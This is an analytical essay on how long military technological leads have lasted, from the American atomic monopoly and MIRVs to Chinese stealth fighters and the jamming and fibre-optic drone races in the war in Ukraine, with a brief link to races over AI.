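The American arsenal was tiny for most of these four years, though two data series disagree about its size. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the lower figures. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives the higher ones. The Soviet estimates come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, by the Indian disarmament group CNDP.

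| Year | American bombs (Department of Energy) | American bombs (Gartner) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

Even the lower series may overstate the arsenal of early 1947, when the United States probably had parts for only seven bombs and had not fully assembled any. That year's war plan required 133 bombs for seventy Soviet cities, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The US Strategy for Nuclear War* (2017). Few people knew about the shortage. Senator Brien McMahon complained in a 1949 speech that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

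By 1950 the United States had sixty times as many bombs as the Soviet Union, and it kept a very large lead in numbers through the 1950s. Its arsenal had been weakest during its monopoly.

The Soviet Union showed little sign of being intimidated in these years. Stalin first responded to Hiroshima by attacking Japan two days earlier than planned, so that the war would not end before he could claim the territory the Allies had promised him. Communist governments took control across Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Holloway says Stalin was determined to deny the Americans any diplomatic benefit from the bomb and thought giving way would only invite more pressure. In 1946 Stalin told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

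*NSC 68*, a secret U.S. National Security Council policy review of April 1950, found that Western military power had not led the Kremlin to relax its pressure. It also admitted that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements.

The bomb may still have deterred Soviet attacks. The Soviet army did not invade Western Europe, and Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 without having attacked the aircraft that supplied the city. But he had other reasons for caution. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and he did not expect another great war for twenty or thirty years. The monopoly's clearest benefit was letting the United States send most of its soldiers home while still promising to defend Western Europe. This reliance on the bomb became a problem when the Soviet test exposed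 how weak Western armies were, and NSC 68 called for a large and expensive build-up.

### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly for preventive war before it ended. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later, even though no attack on it is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) traces the idea to September 1945, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed a memorandum that favoured prompt action abroad if an enemy seemed to be preparing for war. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the army's air forces, said the only defence against the atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". Groves and Arnold's deputy, Ira Eaker, also argued for striking first. The airmen stood to gain from this strategy because it would bring them money at the expense of the army and navy.

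Civilians such as Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill also took up the argument. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, they argued that the democracies should have stopped Hitler before he was ready for war and now had a chance to stop Stalin. A state falling behind in AI might consider sabotage or an attack for much the same reason, since waiting would leave it weaker.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives two main explanations for why the United States rejected preventive war. The diplomat George Kennan had persuaded officials that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, and Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Gentile adds that because of this aversion, even supporters of preventive war tended to speak about it cryptically. This makes the idea's strength hard to measure. According to a discussion in H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks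 the idea was much stronger than many scholars believe.

NSC 68 predicted that in a war the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow but would otherwise have to fight delaying actions while it built up its forces. In that time, the Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe. Holloway mentions a later Russian study that found that even the thousand or so bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. If the study is right, the United States had too few bombs for a decisive attack while it was still safe from atomic retaliation.

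### The Baruch Plan

The other way to deal with the coming Soviet bomb was to agree that nobody should have one. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb fuel. Countries would be allowed to do only harmless nuclear work on their own. If a government seized one of the plants, other governments would have warning and time to respond.

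Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the controls. The American plan never took effect, although ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for it in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

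Each government asked the other to accept its main risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its atomic project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

Distrust made this harder to solve. Holloway points out that the American and Soviet governments had no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of the UN talks. He once shared the physicist Niels Bohr's hope that telling Stalin about the bomb before its use could have led to cooperation. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, though frankness might have made relations less poisonous.

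### When a leader can buy restraint

The Baruch Plan would have required the leader to give up its weapon eventually. In a less ambitious bargain, the leader would stay ahead and compensate its rival for not competing. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain mathematically in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*. They have AI in mind but say the same structure fits other races in which being first matters a great deal.

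In the model, two states each have a stock of discoveries, and one is ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable as well. Each is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, and α/2 to each state if both have it. If the leader has A₁ discoveries and the laggard has A₂, then in each period

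laggard's benefit = αA₂/2

leader's benefit = αA₂/2 + α(A₁ − A₂).

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three. The leader gets 3.15 per period and the laggard 1.35. If the leader makes a sixth discovery and shares its fourth, both gain 0.45 per period. The leader would have gained 0.90 by keeping everything, which is 0.45 more than it gains by sharing. In return for sharing, it is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and it avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

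The size of the gap determines whether both sides will accept the bargain. A laggard close behind has a good chance of winning and prefers to race, while a leader far ahead will probably win anyway and prefers not to share. In one numerical example, the bargain works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries, because the laggard refuses at a gap of one and the leader refuses at three or more. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

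Whether a large lead prevents a race depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out or accepts a deal, but if they are worth a great deal, no lead is large enough to prevent a race. Surprisingly, higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap.

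Sharing knowledge can also work where payment fails. If the leader only pays, its technical lead keeps growing until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will not agree to the bargain. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that some bargains survive even if one side cannot observe whether the other is cheating.

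Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that were close to being able to build them. The superpowers then added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. Today only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about forty could build them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one historian denies the United States saw the treaty as a trade, and that some studies find countries which receive civilian help are more likely to seek the bomb. Many signatories also had American or Soviet protection, so technology was only part of what they received.

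The basic model assumes that both sides know how large the gap is, which was far from true in 1946. Groves thought the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb, while Kurchatov was aiming to have one in 1947. With those beliefs, the United States would have seen no need for a bargain because it thought it was so far ahead, and the Soviet Union would have rejected one because it expected to catch up soon.

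### The hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

After August 1949 the United States tried to restore its lead with the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Truman ordered work to continue on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed to spying (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The decision was public. Beria immediately asked for plans to match it, and Stalin signed them within about a month.

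The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, but its yield was about 0.4 megatons and the design could not be scaled up indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested a true equivalent, with a yield of 1.6 megatons, in November 1955. The American lead therefore lasted nine months if the 1953 bomb counts as a match, and three years if it does not.

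Espionage seems to have mattered much less for the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had attended a conference on it at Los Alamos in 1946 and passed on the ideas discussed there in 1948. Soviet officials showed this material to one group of physicists, but Andrei Sakharov, who came up with the design for the 1953 test, was in another group that had not seen it. Holloway also thinks that the Soviets found the 1955 design themselves, after large American tests in the spring of 1954 had shown them that a better design was possible.

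The next American lead was in missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States deployed them in 1970. The Soviet Union first tested its own in 1973 and deployed them around 1975, so this lead lasted about five years, longer than the atomic monopoly.

The United States came to regret deploying MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. If each carries ten, a hundred missiles can aim two warheads at each of five hundred enemy silos, which gives both sides more reason to fire first in a crisis. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, so the Soviet Union gained more from MIRVs once it had them. The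 two governments had failed to agree on a ban while only the United States had the technology. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences in 1969 and 1970. A 1993 treaty would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never came into force. The United States removed the last extra warheads from its land-based missiles on its own in 2014.

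## Stealth aircraft and precision weapons since the 1970s

By the 1970s the Soviet Union could retaliate against an American nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of its own. That made it hard to believe the United States would start a nuclear war to save Western Europe, where the Soviet side had more troops and tanks. American planners therefore turned to conventional weapons to stop a Soviet advance. The American lead in stealth lasted for decades, far longer than the atomic monopoly or the lead in MIRVs.

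Defence writers call this effort the second offset. An offset strategy uses superior technology to make up for a rival's larger forces, and the first offset was the nuclear build-up of the 1950s. Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) lists four elements of the second: stealth, precision-guided weapons, better sensors, and networks to connect them. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that send very little energy back to the radar, so defenders detect them late or not at all. Precision-guided weapons steer themselves onto a target. The elements depend on each other, because an accurate bomb is useless until someone has found the target and an aircraft can get near it.

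The combination of stealth aircraft and precision weapons was most successful in the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition drove Iraq's forces, which were modelled on the Soviet army, out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of 100 hours, with very few casualties of its own. Iraq was a far weaker opponent than the Soviet Union, so the war did not show how the same weapons would have performed against Soviet forces in Germany. In 2003 the United States again beat Iraq's regular army quickly, then spent years fighting an insurgency against which these weapons helped much less. CNAS (2019) estimates that the technology gave the United States a decisive advantage over regional opponents for more than two decades after the Cold War.

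Stealth spread very slowly, although much of the science was public. In a 1962 journal article, a Soviet physicist explained how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineering professors published on the subject from the 1980s on. Serbia shot down an F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, in 1999, and Russia and China examined the wreck. As late as 2019, Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat that no other country had a stealth bomber like the American B-2 or a fighter equal to the F-22.

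### Why stolen plans were not enough

Gilli and Gilli attribute the slow spread to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million, and the F-35, a newer stealth fighter, has 5.6 million.

Each new part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. A machine with 300 parts contains about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 contains about 45 billion. The parts in most of these pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs that do interact. The margin for error has also shrunk. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

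A country can use foreign designs only if it has what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning suitable laboratories, test sites, machine tools and experienced workers. A century ago it could get most of these from civilian industry. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. By the late Cold War, civilian industry could no longer meet these needs. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

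Japan caught up quickly in warships but later struggled to do so in fighter aircraft. In 1905 most of its warships were British-built, and by 1913 it had two that were larger and faster than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades. Yet the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16C was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

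A country with the right factories would still lack the designers' tacit knowledge. Designers of a modern weapon use judgement to choose among many options, then test and adjust the weapon until it works. They often don't record their reasons in the blueprints. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

A rival also cannot get this knowledge by hiring one brilliant engineer. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector would bring only a small part of what the team knew. Even the original owner can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank, it found few records from the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

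The United States has also considered reproducing its own F-22. It stopped production in 2011, and a 2017 study for the Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 aircraft. That figure must cover new tooling and suppliers as well as recovering lost know-how, but a foreign country copying the aircraft would have to pay for those too.

### China's attempt to copy American fighters

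Gilli and Gilli tested their theory on China because copying should have been easy for it. China's economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, whereas Germany's grew by 88% between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also had Israeli help with radar and fire control, and a Russian licence to build the Su-27 fighter.

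Germany had matched Dreadnought in three to five years, but China took about twenty to field a stealth fighter. It began work in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017. The Americans had needed roughly as long for the F-22. Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 clearly inferior. For example, the small extra wings in front of its main ones make it easier to detect from ahead. Gilli and Gilli suspect China chose this layout because it lacked the software to keep a stealthier shape stable in the air.

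Engines were the worst problem. The F-22 can supercruise, or fly faster than sound without using its afterburner, which adds thrust but burns a lot of fuel and produces heat that makes the aircraft easier to detect. China's J-20 entered service with older engines that could not do this, because its intended engine, the WS-15, was not ready. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and in 2015 one of the new engines exploded in a ground test.

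Less advanced aircraft had trouble too. Engines on the J-11, a Chinese version of the Su-27, at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian original. The J-15 naval fighter had so little thrust that it could only take off from a carrier with half its fuel or four missiles.

The evidence on cost is weaker. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and conclude that copying saved China just 14–20%. Those prices imply a saving of 16–30%. The price of one aircraft is also a poor measure of what copying saves, because a copier would expect to save mainly on research.

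The comparison with Germany is also imperfect because Germany in 1906 had some of the best heavy industry in the world, while China in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet fighter designs of the 1950s and 1960s. China therefore probably spent part of its twenty years building an aircraft industry. It would not have to do that again, so its next aircraft and engines should take less time to develop.

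### Objections to the theory

Gilli and Gilli set out to correct scholars including Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory stresses money and organisation. They quote Horowitz's view that copying a specific technology is not difficult, and a warning that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh (2019) responded in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security* to which Gilli and Gilli also contributed. If hardware is easy to copy, a rich state with a flexible army can catch up quickly, but if Gilli and Gilli are right, such a state may still wait decades for a working engine.

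The objection Gilli and Gilli heard most often was that a government can get any weapon it wants badly enough. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady in an interview for The Diplomat that determination had been enough for imperial Germany and the early Soviet Union because the technology was simpler. China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s, and its engineers still could not work out why their best ones exploded. This is a good reply to anyone who expected quick results, but it leaves open whether a determined government eventually succeeds.

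Robert Farley's criticism, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), is harder to answer. Farley accepts the argument for stealth but notes that many weapons that worry governments are much easier to make. A wide range of industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether they do is largely a matter of choice. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons are the closest modern equivalent of Dreadnought, since they too combine existing technologies, and that China has mastered them better than stealth. Farley also criticizes Gilli and Gilli for leaving out export controls and other legal barriers. If these barriers helped to slow China down, Gilli and Gilli overstate the effect of complexity.

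Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat that second-best stealth is worth little, because a couple of badly tightened fasteners can make an aircraft detectable. This is a fair point about fighters, but it does not apply to missiles, so only part of the second offset was hard to copy.

### What China had by 2026

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not "easily" match American weapons "any time soon", but added that China was not bound to fail. This forecast is difficult to refute because it is so loose. They also quoted a more testable opinion from three defence-industry experts, who thought Chinese engines were one to two generations behind and unlikely to narrow the gap in the near term.

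Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the London defence institute RUSI, gives the aircraft figures below in the institute's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*. His figures are estimates from public sources. The engine figures come from *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*, on the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet.

| | 2020 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
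| J-20 stealth fighters in service | about 50 | about 300 |
| J-20s built per year | about 20 | about 120 |
| J-16 fighters (advanced but not stealthy) in service | 90–100 | about 450 |
| J-16s built per year | 40 | about 100 |
| Maximum thrust of each engine on a new J-20 | about 14 tonnes | about 19 tonnes |

Bronk describes the J-20 of 2020 as relatively immature and the current version, the J-20A, as mature. He expects there to be about 1,000 J-20s of all versions by 2030. A smaller stealth fighter, the J-35, is in early production, and in 2025 China flew at least two prototypes of the next generation of fighters.

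The experts were too pessimistic about engines. A J-20 first flew with two WS-15s in June 2023, and the first production aircraft equipped with them flew on 27 December 2025, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud (2026), which cites Military Watch Magazine. That was close to what ISIC's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) had projected. The WS-15 produces more thrust than the F-22's engine and nearly as much as the F-35's. However, high thrust does not make an engine reliable, and most J-20s in service still have older engines.

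China is now ahead in air-to-air missiles. Bronk writes that the PL-15 and PL-17 have a longer range than any American or European equivalent in service. They are also very fast, so if a Chinese and a Western fighter fire at each other at the same moment, the Chinese missile will probably arrive first. In May 2025 Pakistani J-10CE fighters used the export version of the PL-15 to shoot down at least one Indian Rafale, a modern French fighter. Pakistani officials put the range at 200 km. The Rafale is not a stealth aircraft, so the battle is little evidence of how a J-20 would do against an F-22.

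The F-22 entered service twelve years before the J-20, and twenty years before a production J-20 with the engines China wanted for it, whereas Dreadnought preceded Nassau by less than three years. Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that copying had become slow. But their theory does not estimate how long a determined copier needs, and China moved quickly once it had the industry. They had also written that China was struggling to catch up even with Russia's older types of fighter. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, Bronk concluded a year later that China was building a clear technical lead over Russia in most aspects of combat aircraft.

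Whether the J-20 is as hard to detect as the F-22 remains secret, and the United States may be better at using its stealth aircraft. Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force major, argues in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Chinese Perceptions of Stealth* (2026) that Chinese analysts treat stealth as a technical problem and overlook the planning and experience behind American operations. The institute belongs to the US Air Force, which has an interest in valuing its own experience. Bronk's interviews with aircrew from several air forces in the region suggest that Chinese training has become much more realistic since 2020, partly because former Western pilots have been teaching in China.

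### Keeping American forces at a distance

While China was learning to build stealth fighters, it also worked on making American ones less useful. Its approach, which military writers call anti-access/area denial, is to use missiles, sensors and air defences to make it too dangerous for an enemy to operate nearby. Stealth fighters are hard to detect in the air, but they can be attacked on the ground like any other aircraft, and over the Pacific they depend on airfields, aircraft carriers and large tanker aircraft that have no stealth. An opponent that destroys the runways or tankers with missiles can stop the fighters without having to detect them.

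China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles by 2019, according to a US congressional commission cited in the Cato Institute's *US Conventional Intermediate-Range Missiles*. In August 2020 it fired two into the South China Sea, including at least one anti-ship "carrier killer", a day after an American spy plane had reportedly approached a Chinese naval exercise, according to a report reproduced by the political scientist Andrew Erickson (2020). The Pentagon's assessment, quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), says that China rehearsed strikes on American forces in the Pacific during exercises in 2024. Bronk writes that China can now threaten tankers, carriers and air bases at 1,000 km or more, and that it seems to be testing anti-aircraft missiles with twice that range.

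China has also looked for ways to detect stealth aircraft directly, including low-frequency radar. A stealthy shape does less to weaken the echo of long radio waves, but these radars are less precise and pick up a lot of clutter. Michael Peck's *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, 2026) quotes Ecklebe as saying that the main danger is the network that combines data from radars, passive detectors and satellites, rather than any single Chinese radar or missile. The article also suggests that Chinese leaders may be readier to invade Taiwan if they overrate these sensors.

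The countermeasures are cheap compared with their targets. Gady pointed out to Mauro Gilli that a long-range anti-ship missile costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the newest American carrier costs more than $13 billion. Gilli called the objection valid but replied that the United States can also force its rivals to spend heavily, as the American B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to do on air defence. He added that China is building carriers and fighters too, so it must either doubt its missiles or be wasting money.

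A simpler explanation, from Gilli and Gilli's own article, is that countermeasures can cancel a rival's advantage but do not give a country the same abilities. China wants to keep American carriers away from Taiwan, which missiles may do, but it also wants to be able to control the air over the island and send forces across an ocean, which takes aircraft and ships.

Bronk thinks the United States could still win control of the air in particular places for limited periods. Its stealth aircraft would have to fly from distant bases and rely on vulnerable tankers, so fewer of them could fight at once than the size of the fleet suggests. The American lead in stealth has therefore lost much of its value near China's coast, whatever faults the J-20 still has.

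### Why planners expect too much of new weapons

Strategists often fail to allow for such responses. Lin uses the physicist Herbert York's term, the fallacy of the last move, for the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. American officials thought their country's skill at miniaturisation would keep it ahead in MIRVs for a generation. In 1971 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, called MIRVs the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1973.

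Lin argues more broadly that planners expect too much of new weapons in the short run and too little in the long run. The US Navy spent 15 years and about $500 million on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives. Officials called it revolutionary, but its barrels wore out quickly and it needed more electricity than ships could spare. The navy cancelled it in 2021. Satellite navigation, by contrast, exceeded early expectations. In 1977 government auditors complained that the armed forces had not shown they needed GPS, and in 1991 a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Today almost every American vehicle and weapon uses GPS, and the military worries about depending on it too much.

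Some of the short-run optimism comes from wishful thinking, and some from the memory of radar and the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Institutional incentives add to it. Programme managers who are frank about problems may lose their budget to a rival programme, so they tend to report optimistically whatever they privately believe. Lin's examples are a selection and can't show how often planners are wrong. The second offset largely justified its supporters' hopes.

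Lin thinks military AI has to be judged case by case. The US Air Force uses it to predict part failures on more than 3,000 aircraft. But an experimental program for recognising missiles was right only about 25% of the time when it had to find several missiles in pictures taken from almost directly above. It had been trained on pictures of a single missile, taken at an angle, and it still reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

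Lin recommends independent reviews and spending in stages for large projects. For cheaper equipment, Lin wants soldiers to try out small batches early and adapt them on the spot. Lin estimates that such local work gets less than 1% of the Pentagon's $384.3 billion for research and procurement in 2026.

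## Drones and jamming in the war in Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and in the war that followed, the precision weapons of the second offset were used for the first time against an enemy skilled at jamming. Western governments supplied Ukraine with guided shells, rockets and bombs, and Russia learned to interfere with many of them. Both armies also built millions of small attack drones, and each tried to cut the radio links that controlled the other's drones. A technological lead in this war has usually lasted weeks or months. Many of the figures come from the two armies or from companies that sell to them, and independent checks are rare.

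### GPS-guided shells, rockets and bombs

An Excalibur artillery shell steers towards coordinates that the gun crew enters before firing. Its motion sensors estimate its position, and signals from GPS satellites correct the estimate. Those signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out with noise (jamming) or imitate them with false data (spoofing). The shell then drifts off course.

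Kyiv Post, summarising The New York Times, describes a Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share that hit their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, and the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Ukraine stopped using the shells that year, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, and the United States stopped sending them.

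Jamming was probably the main cause, but the study cannot show how much of the fall it caused. Ukraine fired far fewer shells in the later months, and observers did not see where many of them landed. Kyiv Post suggests that some crews may have skipped the slow programming the shell needs, or entered poor coordinates. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less accurate, including some that do not use GPS. The speed of the decline is also uncertain. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the hit rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks, according to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). In the Ukrainian study, a similar fall took seven months.

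Patt also said that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. That fits the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, better than it fits Excalibur. JDAMs surprised Russia in February 2023, but within weeks some were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Ukraine received a version more resistant to jamming in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The rate was above 60% for much of the year.

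RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* explains why jamming makes a satellite-guided bomb less accurate but not useless. The bomb's receiver needs signals from at least four satellites and can often pick up more, so it can ignore signals from the jammer's direction and use the rest. To prevent this, the defender has to send noise from several directions at once.

Rockets from the American HIMARS launcher destroyed Russian depots and command posts in 2022. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming later made the rockets "completely ineffective", but Ukraine's government still considered them effective. The difference is partly due to the target, because a rocket that lands ten metres off may still wreck a depot but will miss a pontoon bridge.

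A few weapons held up well against jamming. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 bombs, a small American type that Ukraine first received in November 2023, hit their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow missile does not depend on GPS alone because it can compare the ground below with a stored map. But a ground-launched version of the GBU-39 failed in Ukraine, and the fix was slow. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that American engineers were working on it, and deliveries were only about to resume in March 2025, according to Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025).

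Russia's glide bombs also use satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams. Russian engineers responded with better antennas, called Kometa. An antenna with several elements can block signals from particular directions, and more elements let it block more jammers at once. Russia went from four elements to eight by March 2024 and twelve by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence reports that a sixteen-element version is in mass production, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence identified 37 foreign components in Kometa modules, 28 of them American.

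The Ukrainian news site Texty.org.ua estimated the effect by counting bomb craters on satellite images. Few targets stand in open fields, so accurate bombs should land outside fields more often than chance would predict. Near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside fields. Bombs falling at random would have left about 218 craters outside fields, which gives a ratio of 1.3. On the Huliaipole front from May to July 2026, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to 3.5. The measure is rough because Texty compared two different places and does not know what the Russians were aiming at. Accuracy dropped slightly between May and July, which may mean Ukraine's jammers were catching up again.

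### From radio to optical fibre

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it using live video from its camera and usually flies it into the target, where it explodes. Ukrainian troops began using these drones in 2022 because they were short of heavy munitions, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine Russia advance fiber optic drone tech* (2025). Russia copied them and increased production.

Both armies then bought jammers to break the radio link. A portable jammer protects a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Ukrainian operators put the success rate of most FPV missions at only 10–15%, though highly skilled pilots managed 30–50%.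 Some of the jamming came from Ukrainian forces. Pilots changed frequencies to escape it, and jammer operators switched to match. A Russian commander described the same pattern to CNN.

Jamming helped Ukraine invade Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. *Russia Deploys New Fiber-Optic Drones Immune to Jamming*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, credits jamming with disabling Russia's reconnaissance and attack drones there. Russia responded with a drone that unwinds a very thin glass fibre as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. Because the drone has no radio link, jammers cannot affect it and radio detectors do not pick it up. The American TOW anti-tank missile, which trailed a wire, used the same principle during the Cold War.

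A fibre-optic drone needs a bigger frame and battery to carry the spool, which makes it slower and easier to shoot down. Used fibre also glints in the sun and can lead the enemy to the pilot. Alexey Chadaev, who runs the Russian manufacturer, claimed that the fibre breaks in only one or two of every ten launches, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). Army Technology cites reports that these drones miss as much as 80% of the time. Both figures could be true, because a drone with an intact fibre can still miss.

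Russian sources date the first combat use of fiber-optic drones to 13 August 2024, in Kursk. CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields* dates it to spring 2024 and adds that Kyiv did not at first think it needed such drones. SOFX's *Russia deploying fiber optic drones in Kursk* reports that Ukraine's Birds of Magyar unit soon had a captured one to study.

The drone was easy to copy, but obtaining enough fibre and training crews took longer. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, the commander of a leading Ukrainian drone regiment, estimated that about one in ten drone units used fibre effectively (*As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield*, The Kyiv Independent, 2025). *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates Ukraine's surge in production to the middle of 2025, and Ukraine approved more than 80 models within months.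 Russia's lead therefore lasted about ten months, or more than a year if CEPA's date is right.

Ukraine's troops in Kursk depended on a single supply route from Sumy to Sudzha, which Russian drones watched constantly. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, by Sutea's figures, and withdrew in March 2025. Fibre-optic drones were one of several causes, as Russia also used glide bombs and North Korean troops. But a Ukrainian medic who served there blamed the fibre-optic drones for the collapse of supply.

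By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). Ukrainian spools held 10 or 15 kilometres of fibre in early 2025, and the longest-range model now holds about 40. Neither side has found a good defence. Soldiers hang nets over roads and shoot at the drones with shotguns, but some pilots fly under the nets.

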